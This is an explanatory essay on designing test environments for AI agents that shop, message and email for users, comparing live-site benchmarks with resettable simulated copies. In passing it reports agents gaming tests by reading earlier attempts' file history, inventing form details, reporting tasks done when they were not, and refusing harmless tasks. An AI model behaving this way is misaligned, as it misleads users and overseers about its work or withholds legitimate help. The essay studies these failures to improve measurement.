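# Realism and control in simulated environments for testing AI agents that act on a user's behalf

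## What a test environment is, and what realism and control mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, by calling software tools or operating a web browser. Some agents act on a person's behalf, sending emails, answering messages and paying for orders. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes this as a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent that acts for its users. The law firm Cripps, explaining how one of those regulators uses the term, says such systems can make purchases, manage subscriptions and handle customer complaints.

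Developers need somewhere to test an agent like this before users give it access to their bank cards. A real inbox or shop is messy, changes by the minute and connects to other services, so a test there is hard to repeat, hard to score and sometimes harmful. A closed simulation avoids most of these problems, but its builders may leave out the things that make the job hard. Realism means keeping those difficulties in the test, and control means being able to repeat and score the test safely. *WebArena* (2023), an early and widely used set of imitation websites, was designed to be both realistic and reproducible. The main disagreement among people who design agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, is still how much of one aim must be given up for the other.

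### One errand, one test run

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a water filter for under £30, ask their flatmate Maya by chat whether she will be in on Thursday, and email the receipt to the landlord. A person would need about ten minutes, plus however long Maya takes to answer.

Many ordinary things can go wrong, but in a simulation they happen only if somebody thought to include them. The shop's page opens under a cookie banner, followed by a pop-up offering a discount code. The phone holds two contacts called Maya, one of them a former colleague. The only filter under £30 sells out while the agent is waiting for an answer. Maya replies forty minutes late, by email instead of chat, to say that she is out on Thursday but home on Friday, which the instruction did not cover.

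The environment is everything the agent can observe or change during a test. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts users and other agents as part of it. So Maya belongs to the environment, along with the shop, the inbox and the clock. The environment's state is everything in it at a given moment. Meta's *ARE* (2025), a platform for building simulated environments, divides an agent's tools into read tools, which only look something up, and write tools, which change the state. Opening the wrong product page does no damage, but sending a message to the wrong Maya can.

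A test run starts from a state that the tester has prepared: forty filters at set prices, an empty basket, some chat history with both Mayas, the landlord's address among the contacts. The tester gives the instruction. The agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a list of messages, chooses an action, and receives the result as its next observation. This repeats until the agent declares the job finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. Then a verifier, which is a program or another model, decides whether the run succeeded. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as T = (E, s₀, p, V), where E is the environment, s₀ the starting state, p the instruction in ordinary language, and V a function that takes the record of the run and returns success or failure.

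Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state at the end. The two can differ, since an agent may report that the filter is on its way when the shop's database holds no order. For this errand, V should check the final state for exactly one order, for a water filter, at under £30; one question about Thursday in the right chat; and one email to the landlord with the receipt attached. It should also check that nothing else has changed, so that a second filter or a new newsletter subscription counts against the agent.

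Testers run each task several times because a model's output varies between attempts, even from an identical start. They report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and sometimes pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Pass^k matters more to someone who relies on an agent every week. If an agent completes a task three times out of four, and the attempts are independent, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

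### Five parts of realism

Realism is easier to reason about in five parts than as a single scale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a single scale with five levels, from least to most realistic: recorded logs, environments in which a language model generates the tools' responses, isolated sandboxes, real tools in sealed containers, and live systems. That scale works for sorting benchmarks. It works less well for the filter errand, where a tester might pair a live shop with a scripted Maya, because that combination doesn't fit any one level.

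Content is what the environment holds, such as believable products and prices, an inbox with years of clutter, or two people named Maya. Interface is what the agent has to get through to reach the content, such as login pages, cookie banners, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out) and buttons that look alike. A tester can get one right and the other wrong, for example by copying a shop's website perfectly but stocking it with only a dozen products.

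Timing is whether the simulated world changes while the agent works. Huang and colleagues note that most existing environments do not change between an agent's observation and its next action, so the filter cannot sell out while the agent is thinking, and it makes no difference if Maya is late. An asynchronous environment is a simulation in which time passes and events happen regardless of what the agent is doing.

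People are the hardest part of a test environment to simulate. Maya may misread the question, answer half of it, or ask one back. The person who set the errand may have meant a filter jug, not a cartridge. Many benchmarks fill these roles with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person the agent works for or with. Fluent conversation is only part of what the simulation needs. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to test who is acting for whom, what they have delegated, and what the parties have promised each other. For example, if Maya agrees to stay in for the parcel and delivery then moves to Friday, someone should tell her.

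Consequences are the effects of an action beyond the screen, such as money leaving an account, a parcel arriving, or a landlord reading an email and reacting to it. Huang and colleagues define realism as observations that stay consistent with the real world. A convincing confirmation page can meet that standard for a while, but consequences later produce new observations, such as a receipt, a text from the courier, or a fraud alert from the bank. An environment without consequences will eventually show the agent something false or nothing at all.

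### Five parts of control

Control also has several parts. The most basic is reset, which returns the environment to exactly the same starting state before each run. Without it, changes from one run carry over to the next, and an agent may find a filter already in the basket or an answer from Maya to a question it never asked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to clear all old state before every task and to freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests its model gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history left by earlier attempts.

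An environment is deterministic if the same starting state and the same actions, with the same timing, always give the same result. Timing matters when the clock runs freely, because an agent that takes ten seconds longer to act may find the filter gone even though the environment is working correctly. A deterministic environment also doesn't make the whole run repeatable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark of ten purpose-built websites, guarantees repeatable conditions but notes that random sampling inside the model, or changes to the service that supplies it, can still alter a run.

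Control also includes being able to see the environment's state. The operator of an imitation shop can open the database and count orders, while a tester on a live site sees only the confirmation page, as any customer would. Control also includes being able to edit conditions, so that a tester can make the filter sell out at minute three for every agent under comparison. Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) complain in *REAL* that no one can configure a live site to do this. The last part of control is safety, meaning that a run charges nobody's card and bothers no actual landlord.

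A tester can have some of these without the others. Using a dedicated bank card and a shop with a generous returns policy makes testing on a live site fairly safe, but does not make it deterministic.

### Reproducible, verifiable, valid

Designers want control largely because it makes a test reproducible, meaning that others can run it again under the same conditions. People confuse reproducibility with two other properties, but a test can have any one of the three without the others. A test is verifiable if someone can decide whether a run succeeded, and valid if its score is evidence of how the agent would perform in real use.

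A test can be reproducible without being useful. For example, an agent might be told to choose the nicest of three filters in a simple simulated shop that never changes. Anyone can rerun this test, but nobody can settle which filter is nicest, and a choice among three products shows almost nothing about how well the agent would run errands.

Suppose a tester asks an agent how many reviews a filter has on a live shop's page. The tester can check the answer against the same page, so the test is verifiable, though reading one number is much simpler than a typical errand. By evening the count has changed and the recorded answer is wrong, a problem benchmark designers call drift. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a collection of tedious browsing tasks, avoids live sites because listings and review counts change so often. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists location, time of day and temporary server changes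 as other reasons two live runs may differ.

For validity alone, imagine that someone lets the agent do the errand for real. It goes all right, more or less. The filter is not quite the one they would have picked, and Maya found the second reminder a bit much. Nobody can stage that afternoon again, and no agreed rule turns it into a pass or a fail. Yet it is better evidence about real use than either of the other two tests. (Strictly, it is the observation that is valid here, since there is no score. That is also why such an afternoon cannot serve as a benchmark.)

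A test that is reproducible and verifiable but not valid is worrying because its results look clean. Zhu and colleagues found a case in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Some of its tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returns an empty reply passes them. The same problem can arise in the errand. If every filter in the shop costs £35, the agent should report back, but a verifier that only checks that no order was placed will also pass an agent that never opened the shop.

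Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity, which comes under "verifiable" above, means that the verdict indicates success. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. A benchmark may satisfy both and still mislead, because a task must also follow the workflow that people in the field actually use, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, borrows two stricter questions from psychological testing: whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score, and whether the score predicts performance in deployment. For simulations, the shortfall on the second question is called the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a tester measures in the simulation and what would happen in real use.

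### Why the two aims seem to conflict

Savadikar and colleagues point out that live online shops are realistic but keep changing, while hand-built ones are controllable but narrow.

1. The real shop, the real inbox and the real Maya are the most realistic ones available, and the tester runs none of them. (Practical)
2. Nobody can reset, freeze, inspect or edit what somebody else runs. (Practical)
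3. Testers have to build any world that they do run, and builders short of time and money leave out the clutter. (Practical)
4. A test that repeats one situation exactly leaves out the way situations vary from day to day. (Logical)
5. An order cannot reach the shop and also stop before it gets there. (Logical)
6. Therefore, whoever adds realism gives up control, and whoever adds control gives up realism.

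The first three premises describe current arrangements, which could change. A retailer could test agents on its own site, or lend outsiders a resettable version of it. Maya is a harder case, because nobody can wipe her memory between runs. Premise 3 depends on how much it takes to build a simulation. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, also complain that controlled sites are unrealistically clean, with no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays, so they add these on purpose. Savadikar and colleagues likewise argue that the bottleneck is methodological, because the field lacks a scalable way to build good simulations. If they are right, premise 3 will weaken as the tools improve.

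Premise 4 holds for a single frozen world but not for a collection of them, because a tester can freeze a hundred different shops and get the variation back by moving between them. Premise 5 does identify a real incompatibility, but only between one part of realism, consequences, and one part of control, safety. In the errand, if the tester blocks the purchase at the last moment, no receipt arrives and the agent has nothing to send to the landlord. An imitation shop can issue an imitation receipt, which lets the agent complete the third step, but still no money moves.

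So the conclusion in line 6 is stronger than the premises support. A paper in the philosophy of science, *Why a Trade-Off?* (Jiménez-Buedo and Miller, 2010), examines the common belief that tighter control over a social-science experiment makes its findings more secure inside the laboratory and less likely to hold outside it. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller found no grounds for a general rule. They argue that "artificiality" is too vague to support one, and that each artificial feature needs its own argument. They also point out that relaxing control does not make prediction any easier. The same applies to testing agents. If a run fails because the shop was showing half its visitors a different checkout page, and the tester has no way of knowing this, the tester learns very little about the agent.

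Their defence of the laboratory applies less well to agent benchmarks. It relies on the fact that most experiments look for general causal tendencies and do not try to predict what will happen in one particular setting. People who consult a benchmark often want that prediction, such as whether an agent will buy their filter. For them, a missing pop-up or a flatmate who is too punctual is a defect until someone shows that it makes no difference.

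Designers have taken four main approaches. Live testing runs the agent on real websites that the tester does not control. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this, blocking only the final request that would commit the order. A fixed copy is a closed imitation of a website or app that the tester hosts and can reset, like the replicas of well-known consumer sites that Garg and colleagues built. A simulation with its own clock lets replies arrive and plans change while the agent is still working, as in Gaia2, the benchmark that Meta released with *ARE*. The fourth approach uses language models to generate many artificial worlds instead of perfecting one by hand. Savadikar and colleagues do this for shops, and Yuan and colleagues for websites more broadly.

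## The case for testing on live websites

People test agents on live websites because customers care whether the errand gets done. A real shop makes the agent log in, rejects a badly formatted phone number, has its own checkout layout and tries to block visitors that behave like bots. Any of these can stop an errand, so success on simplified imitation sites does not show that an agent can finish an errand on a real one. Zhang and colleagues built ClawBench, released in April 2026, for this reason. Earlier live benchmarks mostly asked agents to look things up, and the benchmarks that asked agents to change something mostly used imitation sites. ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 real sites, typically ending in an order, a booking or an application.

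The best argument for testing on live websites is that nobody has to guess in advance what will go wrong. One ClawBench task asks for car insurance quotes from Insurify, an American comparison site, while the fictional user lives in Toronto. The form rejected the Canadian postcode and later did not register the first attempt to enter a date. The model Qwen 3.5 got past both problems and continued through about forty screens to the quotes. Someone building an imitation insurance site would probably not have thought of either obstacle. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists elaborate date pickers, endless scrolling and pages embedded in other pages as features that simulated sites often lack.

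### Blocking the order at the last moment

Each ClawBench task begins with someone naming a site they use and something they would do there. An annotator writes this up as an instruction, then completes the task in the same recording browser that the agents will use. The annotator identifies the one web request (a message from the browser to the site) in that run that would commit the action, such as placing an order, and records the request's address, type and required fields.

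The agent then gets the same instruction, a browser with no cookies or history, a fictional identity called Alex Green, a disposable email address and thirty minutes. A browser extension records what it clicks and types while another program monitors the outgoing network traffic. Requests go through until one matches the annotator's description. The program saves the contents of that request, blocks it from reaching the site and ends the run.

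Zhang and colleagues report that this blocked the right request in 100% of the human reference runs and never blocked ordinary navigation. They also classified 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change something on a site, and nearly all were tracking, advertising or technical traffic. They inspected the 464 requests that contained words like "submit" or "payment" and found that none had an irreversible effect.

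That is good evidence that the block prevents unwanted orders, but many runs passed without triggering it. Across 1,224 agent runs (eight models on 153 tasks), the block fired 111 times, while the published success rates add up to 215 passes. So at least 104 passes, nearly half, came without a captured request. The scoring rules explain some of this, because an agent can pass by doing everything up to a phone-verification step. Also, for tasks behind a payment wall, the guide that Zhang and colleagues publish with the software says they set a pattern that no request can match. Safety in those tasks depends on the agent having no valid card. Agents also register accounts during the tests, so some real companies presumably now have accounts in the name of Alex Green.

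The block can also fire too early. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put suitable products in the basket and was halfway through typing the street address when its run ended. Zhang and colleagues report that the checkout page had sent a preliminary request with the address still empty, and that this request triggered the check. According to their software guide, a trigger shuts the agent down. The test equipment may well have ended the run, although they present it as the agent failing to commit.

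### How far to trust the judge

Finally, a model judges the agent's run as a pass or a fail, using the instruction, the human run and the captured request if there is one. In the original study, this judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. Zhang and colleagues found that its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

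The second figure is weaker evidence for the judge than it looks. GPT-5.4 failed nearly every run, so a judge that failed all of them without looking would have agreed with the humans 91.5% of the time. The published rates also imply that the judge passed 10 of the 153 runs, the humans passed 13, and they disagreed about 23. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, the judge and the humans passed none of the same runs, unless the table contains a misprint. The same arithmetic is reassuring for Sonnet 4.6, because the humans also passed 47 of the 51 runs that the judge passed.

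Some of the judge's verdicts are hard to defend from the user's side. The judge passed a run in which the agent made up a phone number for a charity's form. It also passed the Insurify run, in which Qwen 3.5 replaced the Toronto postcode with one from New York, although quotes for a car in New York are of little use to someone in Toronto.

### The scores, and the software around the model

In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3%, Qwen 3.5 second with 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 second to last with 6.5%. Every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, though a person had completed every one, typically in four or five minutes.

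All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw. A harness is the software that shows a model the page and turns its decisions into clicks. Zhang and colleagues have since published results for the same tasks in another harness, Hermes, and every model with results in both did much better in Hermes.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
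| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the original study, reached 61.4% in Hermes. Some of the improvement could come from changes to the sites between the two rounds, but the harness is the more likely cause. A live score therefore measures a model together with its harness, so the 33.3% does not measure the ability of Sonnet 4.6 alone.

How the judge handles doubtful cases matters about as much. On a newer set of 130 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.6% when the judge accepted anything that did not contradict the instruction, and 24.6% when the judge failed ambiguous cases. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and 18.5% under the same two rules. These results date from about May 2026, so they do not cover models from late 2026. Princeton HAL has paused adding new models to its leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web*, another live benchmark, while it works on measuring reliability.

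Zhang and colleagues say that two runs of the same model on the newer set give scores within two percentage points of each other. If that holds widely, overall scores on live sites are steadier than single runs. However, the example they offer for others to check is a model that passed 3 of 129 tasks, and a model that fails almost every task will get fairly similar scores each time.

### Why the agents failed

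Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs closely and tagged the causes, sometimes giving a run more than one.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Anti-bot wall | 8 |
| Stopped just before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details | 2 |

Only the last three causes, with nine tags between them, plainly show a lack of skill. The eight anti-bot cases are less clear, because sites look for behaviour that differs from a person's. Agents in ClawBench left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with around 200 for people, and never moved a mouse across the page. Zillow, a property site, required GLM-5 to press and hold a button to prove it was human. GLM-5 recognised the obstacle but failed to get past it, then went to another rental site, where it submitted nothing.

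Supporters of live testing are right to count this as a failure, because the user who wanted a flat didn't get one. But it tells a developer less about what to fix. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) argues that failures on live sites mix what the agent could not do with what the site did not allow. How often sites block an agent also depends on the test setup. An agent working in its user's own browser, with years of cookies and an account already logged in, would probably be blocked less often than one that starts with an empty browser and a new email address.

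Live benchmarks score these cases differently. In ClawBench, an agent that cannot solve a CAPTCHA fails the task. *Emergence WebVoyager* calls the expectation that agents get past CAPTCHAs by themselves "unrealistic and ethically problematic", and lets a human step in.

Refusals are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues say that agents frequently refuse harmless tasks, but their table of failures doesn't include refusals. GPT-5.4 is the most obvious candidate. It ended 85 of its 153 runs by itself, and in at least half of them the browser sent no web requests. It may have refused the tasks, or it may have failed to work OpenClaw's browser controls. Its much better score in Hermes suggests that OpenClaw was a large part of the problem. Some refusals might also be reasonable, since ten of the tasks involve posting ratings or reviews, and the agent would have to make up Alex Green's opinions.

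An agent may stop just before the final submission because it is cautious about spending money, because it runs out of time (GLM-5 hit the thirty-minute limit in 69 runs), or because the block makes it lose its browser, as on Soko Glam. Many users would want an assistant to check with them before paying, but agents in ClawBench are instructed not to ask.

### The gap from sandbox scores

Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65% and 75% on well-known benchmarks that use closed environments, according to a news report on the work of Zhang and colleagues. The researchers take its drop to 33.3% on real sites as a sign that success in controlled settings does not carry over.

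Success on closed benchmarks may not carry over to live websites, but comparing those benchmarks with ClawBench cannot show this, because they differ in more than the setting. ClawBench asks for orders and long forms, while the closed benchmarks include many lookups and, in OSWorld, work in desktop programs. The closed benchmarks use scripts to inspect the final state, whereas ClawBench uses a model to read a recording. The harness also affects scores. On live sites, moving Sonnet 4.6 from OpenClaw to Hermes raised its score by almost 24 points, more than half the gap between ClawBench and the closed benchmarks. To isolate the effect of the setting, a tester would have to give the same agent the same task on a real shop's website and on a close copy of it.

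### What a live test has to leave out

Blocking one request only works if one request does all the damage. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded several kinds of task:

- paid subscriptions, and real payments with no safe point at which to block them
- sites that demand a phone code or a government ID
- changes to account settings that the testers could not contain
- tasks with several irreversible steps in a row

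The water-filter errand would fail the last of these because the message to Maya is irreversible and comes in the middle of the task, and because a blocked order leaves no receipt to send. *CAP* (2026), a live benchmark covering 108 sites, goes further and excludes purchases, sent emails and anything that depends on private account data.

Tests on live websites have real content, interfaces and timing, but very little of the other two parts of realism, people and consequences. That is a large omission when the agent's job is to write to a user's flatmate and spend the user's money, and it weakens the claim that only a live site can show whether an errand gets done.

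### Drift

*WebPageBench* (2026) summarises the usual complaint that live benchmarks cover hundreds of sites but have to rely on judge models and contend with anti-bot defences and changing content. The changing content is the main objection because it gradually invalidates the test.

Two groups have measured how quickly tasks on live websites go out of date, both using Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks that people recorded on real websites. Pan and colleagues (2024), who built the live benchmark WebCanvas, found that 12% of the tasks they sampled had expired within a year. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), who built Online-Mind2Web, found that nearly half were out of date after two years. At a steady loss of 12% a year, less than a quarter would have been lost by then, so either the loss sped up or the second group applied a stricter standard. Even a 12% loss makes it harder to compare this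 year's agents with last year's.

A changed answer is easier to miss than an expired task, which nobody can complete. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) studied changed answers on live tool servers, which agents call directly instead of through a web page. It replayed 246 recorded runs with no model involved and compared the results of 938 completed calls with the recordings. Where the two differed, the call had almost always worked and returned something new. Counting every unexplained failure as a broken call would put the broken share at 26% at most. When a call works but returns something new, a tester with an old answer key would see no error message, and the agent would seem to have got the answer wrong.

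Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a ClawBench run exactly, so they publish the recordings. Others can then check why a run passed or failed, and challenge the verdict, even after the site has changed. But the recordings don't make it possible to give next year's agent the same test.

### Inflated and inconsistent scores

Scores can mislead when many teams run a changing test in their own ways, as happened with WebVoyager, a live benchmark from 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 sites. By early 2025, several companies were reporting success rates above 80%. When Xue and colleagues tested leading agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, their scores dropped sharply. Apart from OpenAI's Operator, many of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

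The audit in *Emergence WebVoyager* helps explain the high numbers. Two annotators reviewed all 643 tasks. About 15% of the tasks, such as finding the world record for the men's 100 metres, were so easy that a model could probably answer from memory or with one search. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Teams moved these dates forward by different amounts, often without reporting how far. Later dates can make a task harder because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Teams also dropped different tasks and judged success differently.

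| Agent | Reported success | Tasks the team dropped | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | none | people |
| Convergence | 82% | 3 | program, then people |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 8 | program |
| Operator | 87% | unknown number | unknown |
| Browser Use | 89% | 55 | program, people rechecked failures |

Browser Use's method could only raise its score, because its reviewers corrected false failures but never looked for false successes. Skyvern's team also made some of the remaining tasks easier. For example, one task lowered the rating a recipe needed from five stars to 4.5.

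The auditors then ran Operator on their own revised set of 535 tasks and measured a success rate of 68.6%, against the 87% that OpenAI had reported. Part of that gap arises because the revised set replaces easy tasks with harder ones and fails an agent that finds the answer on the wrong site. (Most of the auditors work at Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E.) Operator's success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to about 35% on Booking.com, and this spread is perhaps more useful to a prospective user than either average.

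Supporters of live testing found these faults themselves and can fix most of them, though they can't stop the sites from changing. *Emergence WebVoyager* sets dates relative to the day of the test, names the required site, recommends running tests from the United States and allows retries only when something outside the agent went wrong. Two people review each task, and their verdicts matched 95.9% of the time.

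### Choosing answers that keep still

Designers can reduce drift by asking only for information that is unlikely to change. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the live web and turns it into slides, a document or a spreadsheet. In a typical task, the agent makes a presentation for 12-year-olds on the history of video games. The designers aimed for facts that appear on several websites and do not depend on the date, so an agent can still complete a task if any one page disappears.

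Testing on a saved collection of pages would limit the sources an agent could find, which defeats the purpose when the task is to search. The Internet Archive is also a poor substitute for live websites because it limits how quickly agents can load its pages, and its copies of obscure sites are often broken.

KNOWS also makes results easier to check than they usually are in live testing. The finished work is in Google's online office tools, in an account the tester can inspect, so a program can check directly whether a heading is bold or a citation is in the lower left corner. Models judge what a program can't, such as whether a picture suits its subject. An expert who reviewed 100 of the resulting verdicts agreed with 82. The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks.

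This takes 9 to 18 hours of expert time per task, and Gill and colleagues still expect some tasks to become outdated, so they have a policy for repairing or retiring them. *CAP* takes a similar approach, using date ranges instead of fixed dates and accepting several answers instead of one, but its builders still warn that scores will drift.

Avoiding facts that change works well for research tasks on subjects like the history of video games. It works badly for shopping, because the price of a water filter, whether it is in stock and when it can arrive change all the time, and a designer who avoids such facts has to leave out most of what a buying agent does.

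## The case for fixed copies that can be reset

Designers of fixed copies argue that agents can be compared meaningfully only if they are all tested in the same environment. If one agent buys a water filter on a live site and another fails, testers cannot go back to check whether both saw the same version of the shop. Testers who run their own copy of the shop can guarantee the same conditions for every agent. They can also test safely and inspect the shop's database.

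### From one imitation shop to several sites

WebShop, which Yao and colleagues released in 2022, was a single simulated shop with real product data from Amazon. Agents could move around it freely and a program could check the result, but *WebArena* rates its environment as not realistic and its tasks as not varied.

*WebArena* reused some of that product data a year later. Its shop runs on Adobe Magento, software that real shops use, and lists about 90,000 products with prices, options, pictures and reviews. The team also went through their own browser histories to see what else people do online, and added a forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store. The shop's customer has more than 35 past orders over two years, so an agent can look up when this person last bought shampoo.

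Each site comes as a Docker image, a sealed package that contains the software and its database. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

Several earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence, so an agent that found another valid route would fail. The *WebArena* programs check the result instead. If the task is to ask on a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the question.

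An early experiment shows what a constant world is good for. The builders had told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. When they deleted that sentence, GPT-4's total rose from 95 of the 812 tasks to 117, although it recognised fewer of the impossible ones. The websites were the same both times, so the change came either from the sentence or from the randomness of the model. On live sites there would have been a third suspect. (GPT-3.5 did slightly worse without the sentence. With one run per task it is hard to know how much of either change was luck.)

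### One run in REAL

Garg and colleagues built REAL from copies of 11 well-known websites, including Omnizon (Amazon), GoMail (Gmail), UDriver (Uber) and Staynb (Airbnb). It has 112 tasks. The team hosts the copies, so other testers don't have to run their own servers, which *WebArena* requires.

In one example request, the user asks the agent to book the last place they stayed in London for 12 to 14 December, provided it has at least 4.5 stars, and to message the landlord with a reminder of the earlier stay.

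1. The test software opens a browser and loads a configuration page. The page's address carries the settings for the run, such as how slowly the site responds. The tester can also order a fault. In UDriver, for example, one setting makes the search for a driver fail.
2. The site loads its fixed data. Prices, availability and old messages never change, and the site's date stays put, so the last London stay is always the same one.
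3. The agent, already logged in, clicks and types its way through the site. The site saves every change in the browser's local storage, a small store of data that a website keeps on the user's own machine.
4. When the agent thinks it has finished, it opens a submission page. The test software captures the final storage and any written answer.
5. A program works out what changed between the starting storage and the final storage, and compares the changes with a list of expected values. Every value has to match exactly. If the task also asks for information, a language model marks the written answer against a rubric.
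6. Opening another page clears the storage for the next run.

Comparing the state before and after a run catches mistakes that the agent missed. Garg and colleagues describe agents that had to put two items in an Omnizon basket, added one, pressed the wrong button for the other, and checked out as if both were there. The comparison reveals the error because the stored order contains only one item.

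REAL stores its state in the same browser that the agent controls, and some agents may run their own code there, so an agent could in principle write a booking into storage without using the site. However, Garg and colleagues verify leaderboard entries by hand.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) applies the same comparison to 224 office tasks in which agents write code to call the APIs of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar instead of using a screen. It also varies whether the agents can read the documentation, an experiment that requires everything else to stay the same.

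Seeing the state during a run is even more useful. The ten sites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* log each meaningful step, such as opening a product page or applying a filter, while the agent sees only the ordinary web page. Three small models tested on these sites had similar success rates, between 34% and 37%. Among them, UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%) but completed the task less often after finding it (73.9% against 78.6%), so their developers would want to work on different things. Because all runs of a task use the same environment, a tester can also compare a successful run with a failed one and find the last point at which they matched.

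### What Thinkingbox checks

Microsoft's Thinkingbox takes this approach a long way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks at five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's support desk. The agent works through software tools, not web pages. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives details only when the agent asks for them.

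Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives a small example in which a guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and the support ticket is open. By the end, the list must include a request for a quiet room away from lifts and ice machines, and the ticket must be solved with the right resolution recorded. The agent can look things up in any order. It fails if it tells the guest the request has gone through but leaves the list empty.

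After each run, a program compares the whole database with the expected one. The run fails if a value is wrong, a change is missing, or there is an extra change. For 30 tasks, a model also checks the agent's final message for specific content, such as a warning that the hotel can't guarantee the room. The message doesn't count in the other 477 tasks, so an agent that does the work correctly but misdescribes it still passes.

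Li and colleagues looked back at 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many had looked successful.

| What the failed run looked like | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Ended normally | 84.9% |
| Ended normally, after at least one write action | 80.9% |
| The same, with no error in the last tool response | 67.2% |

These are crude signs of success, and a careful judge reading the whole transcript would catch some of the failures. But they show how normal a failed run can look. In 43% of the failures, the database also contained a change that should not have been there, which a user might not notice for days.

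### Twenty attempts at the same task

Every model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. Each attempt ran in its own session and started from the same records. The simulated user's wording varied between attempts, so the runs test whether an agent copes with small differences in conversation as well as whether it acts the same way each time.

When an agent repeats a task on a live shopping site, the site itself might cause a later attempt to fail. In Thinkingbox, such a failure comes from the agent, the simulated user's phrasing, or a technical fault, since Li and colleagues count technical faults as failures.

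With repeated runs, testers can report pass^k as well as pass@1. Nobody knows an agent's true chance of completing a task k times in a row, so testers estimate it from c successes in n runs with a formula that τ-bench introduced for this purpose:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top of the fraction counts the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and the bottom counts all groups of k runs. An agent that succeeds in 15 of 20 runs has an estimated pass^3 of C(15, 3) / C(20, 3) = 455 / 1,140, or 39.9%. Testers calculate this estimate for each task and average the results.

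Cubing the observed rate, 15/20, gives 42.2%. The result of this shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

When k equals n, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. With 20 runs, pass^20 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent never failed. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks all 20 times, for a pass^20 of 47.53%, compared with a pass@1 of 66.50%.

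Together, those two numbers show that Opus 5's successes are spread unevenly across tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of passing every task, independently each time, its chance of passing any one task 20 times in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. Across 507 tasks, we would expect 0.15 perfect records, so most likely none, but it had 241.

The 66.5% is an average over tasks that Opus 5 completed with very different reliability, so it does not describe a typical task. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks (nearly half) every time and never passed 106 (about a fifth). On the remaining 160, it succeeded in about 60% of attempts. Roughly 70% of all its successes came from the tasks it never failed.

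"Dependably" may be too strong, because an agent with a true success rate of 86% on a task would still pass it 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. More runs would probably reveal failures on a few of the 241 tasks.

Kimi-K3 has a lower pass@1, 57.37%, and a very different spread. The difference in spread is easier to see when comparing Kimi-K3 with GPT-6 Astra, because their pass@1 scores are within one percentage point of each other.

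| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

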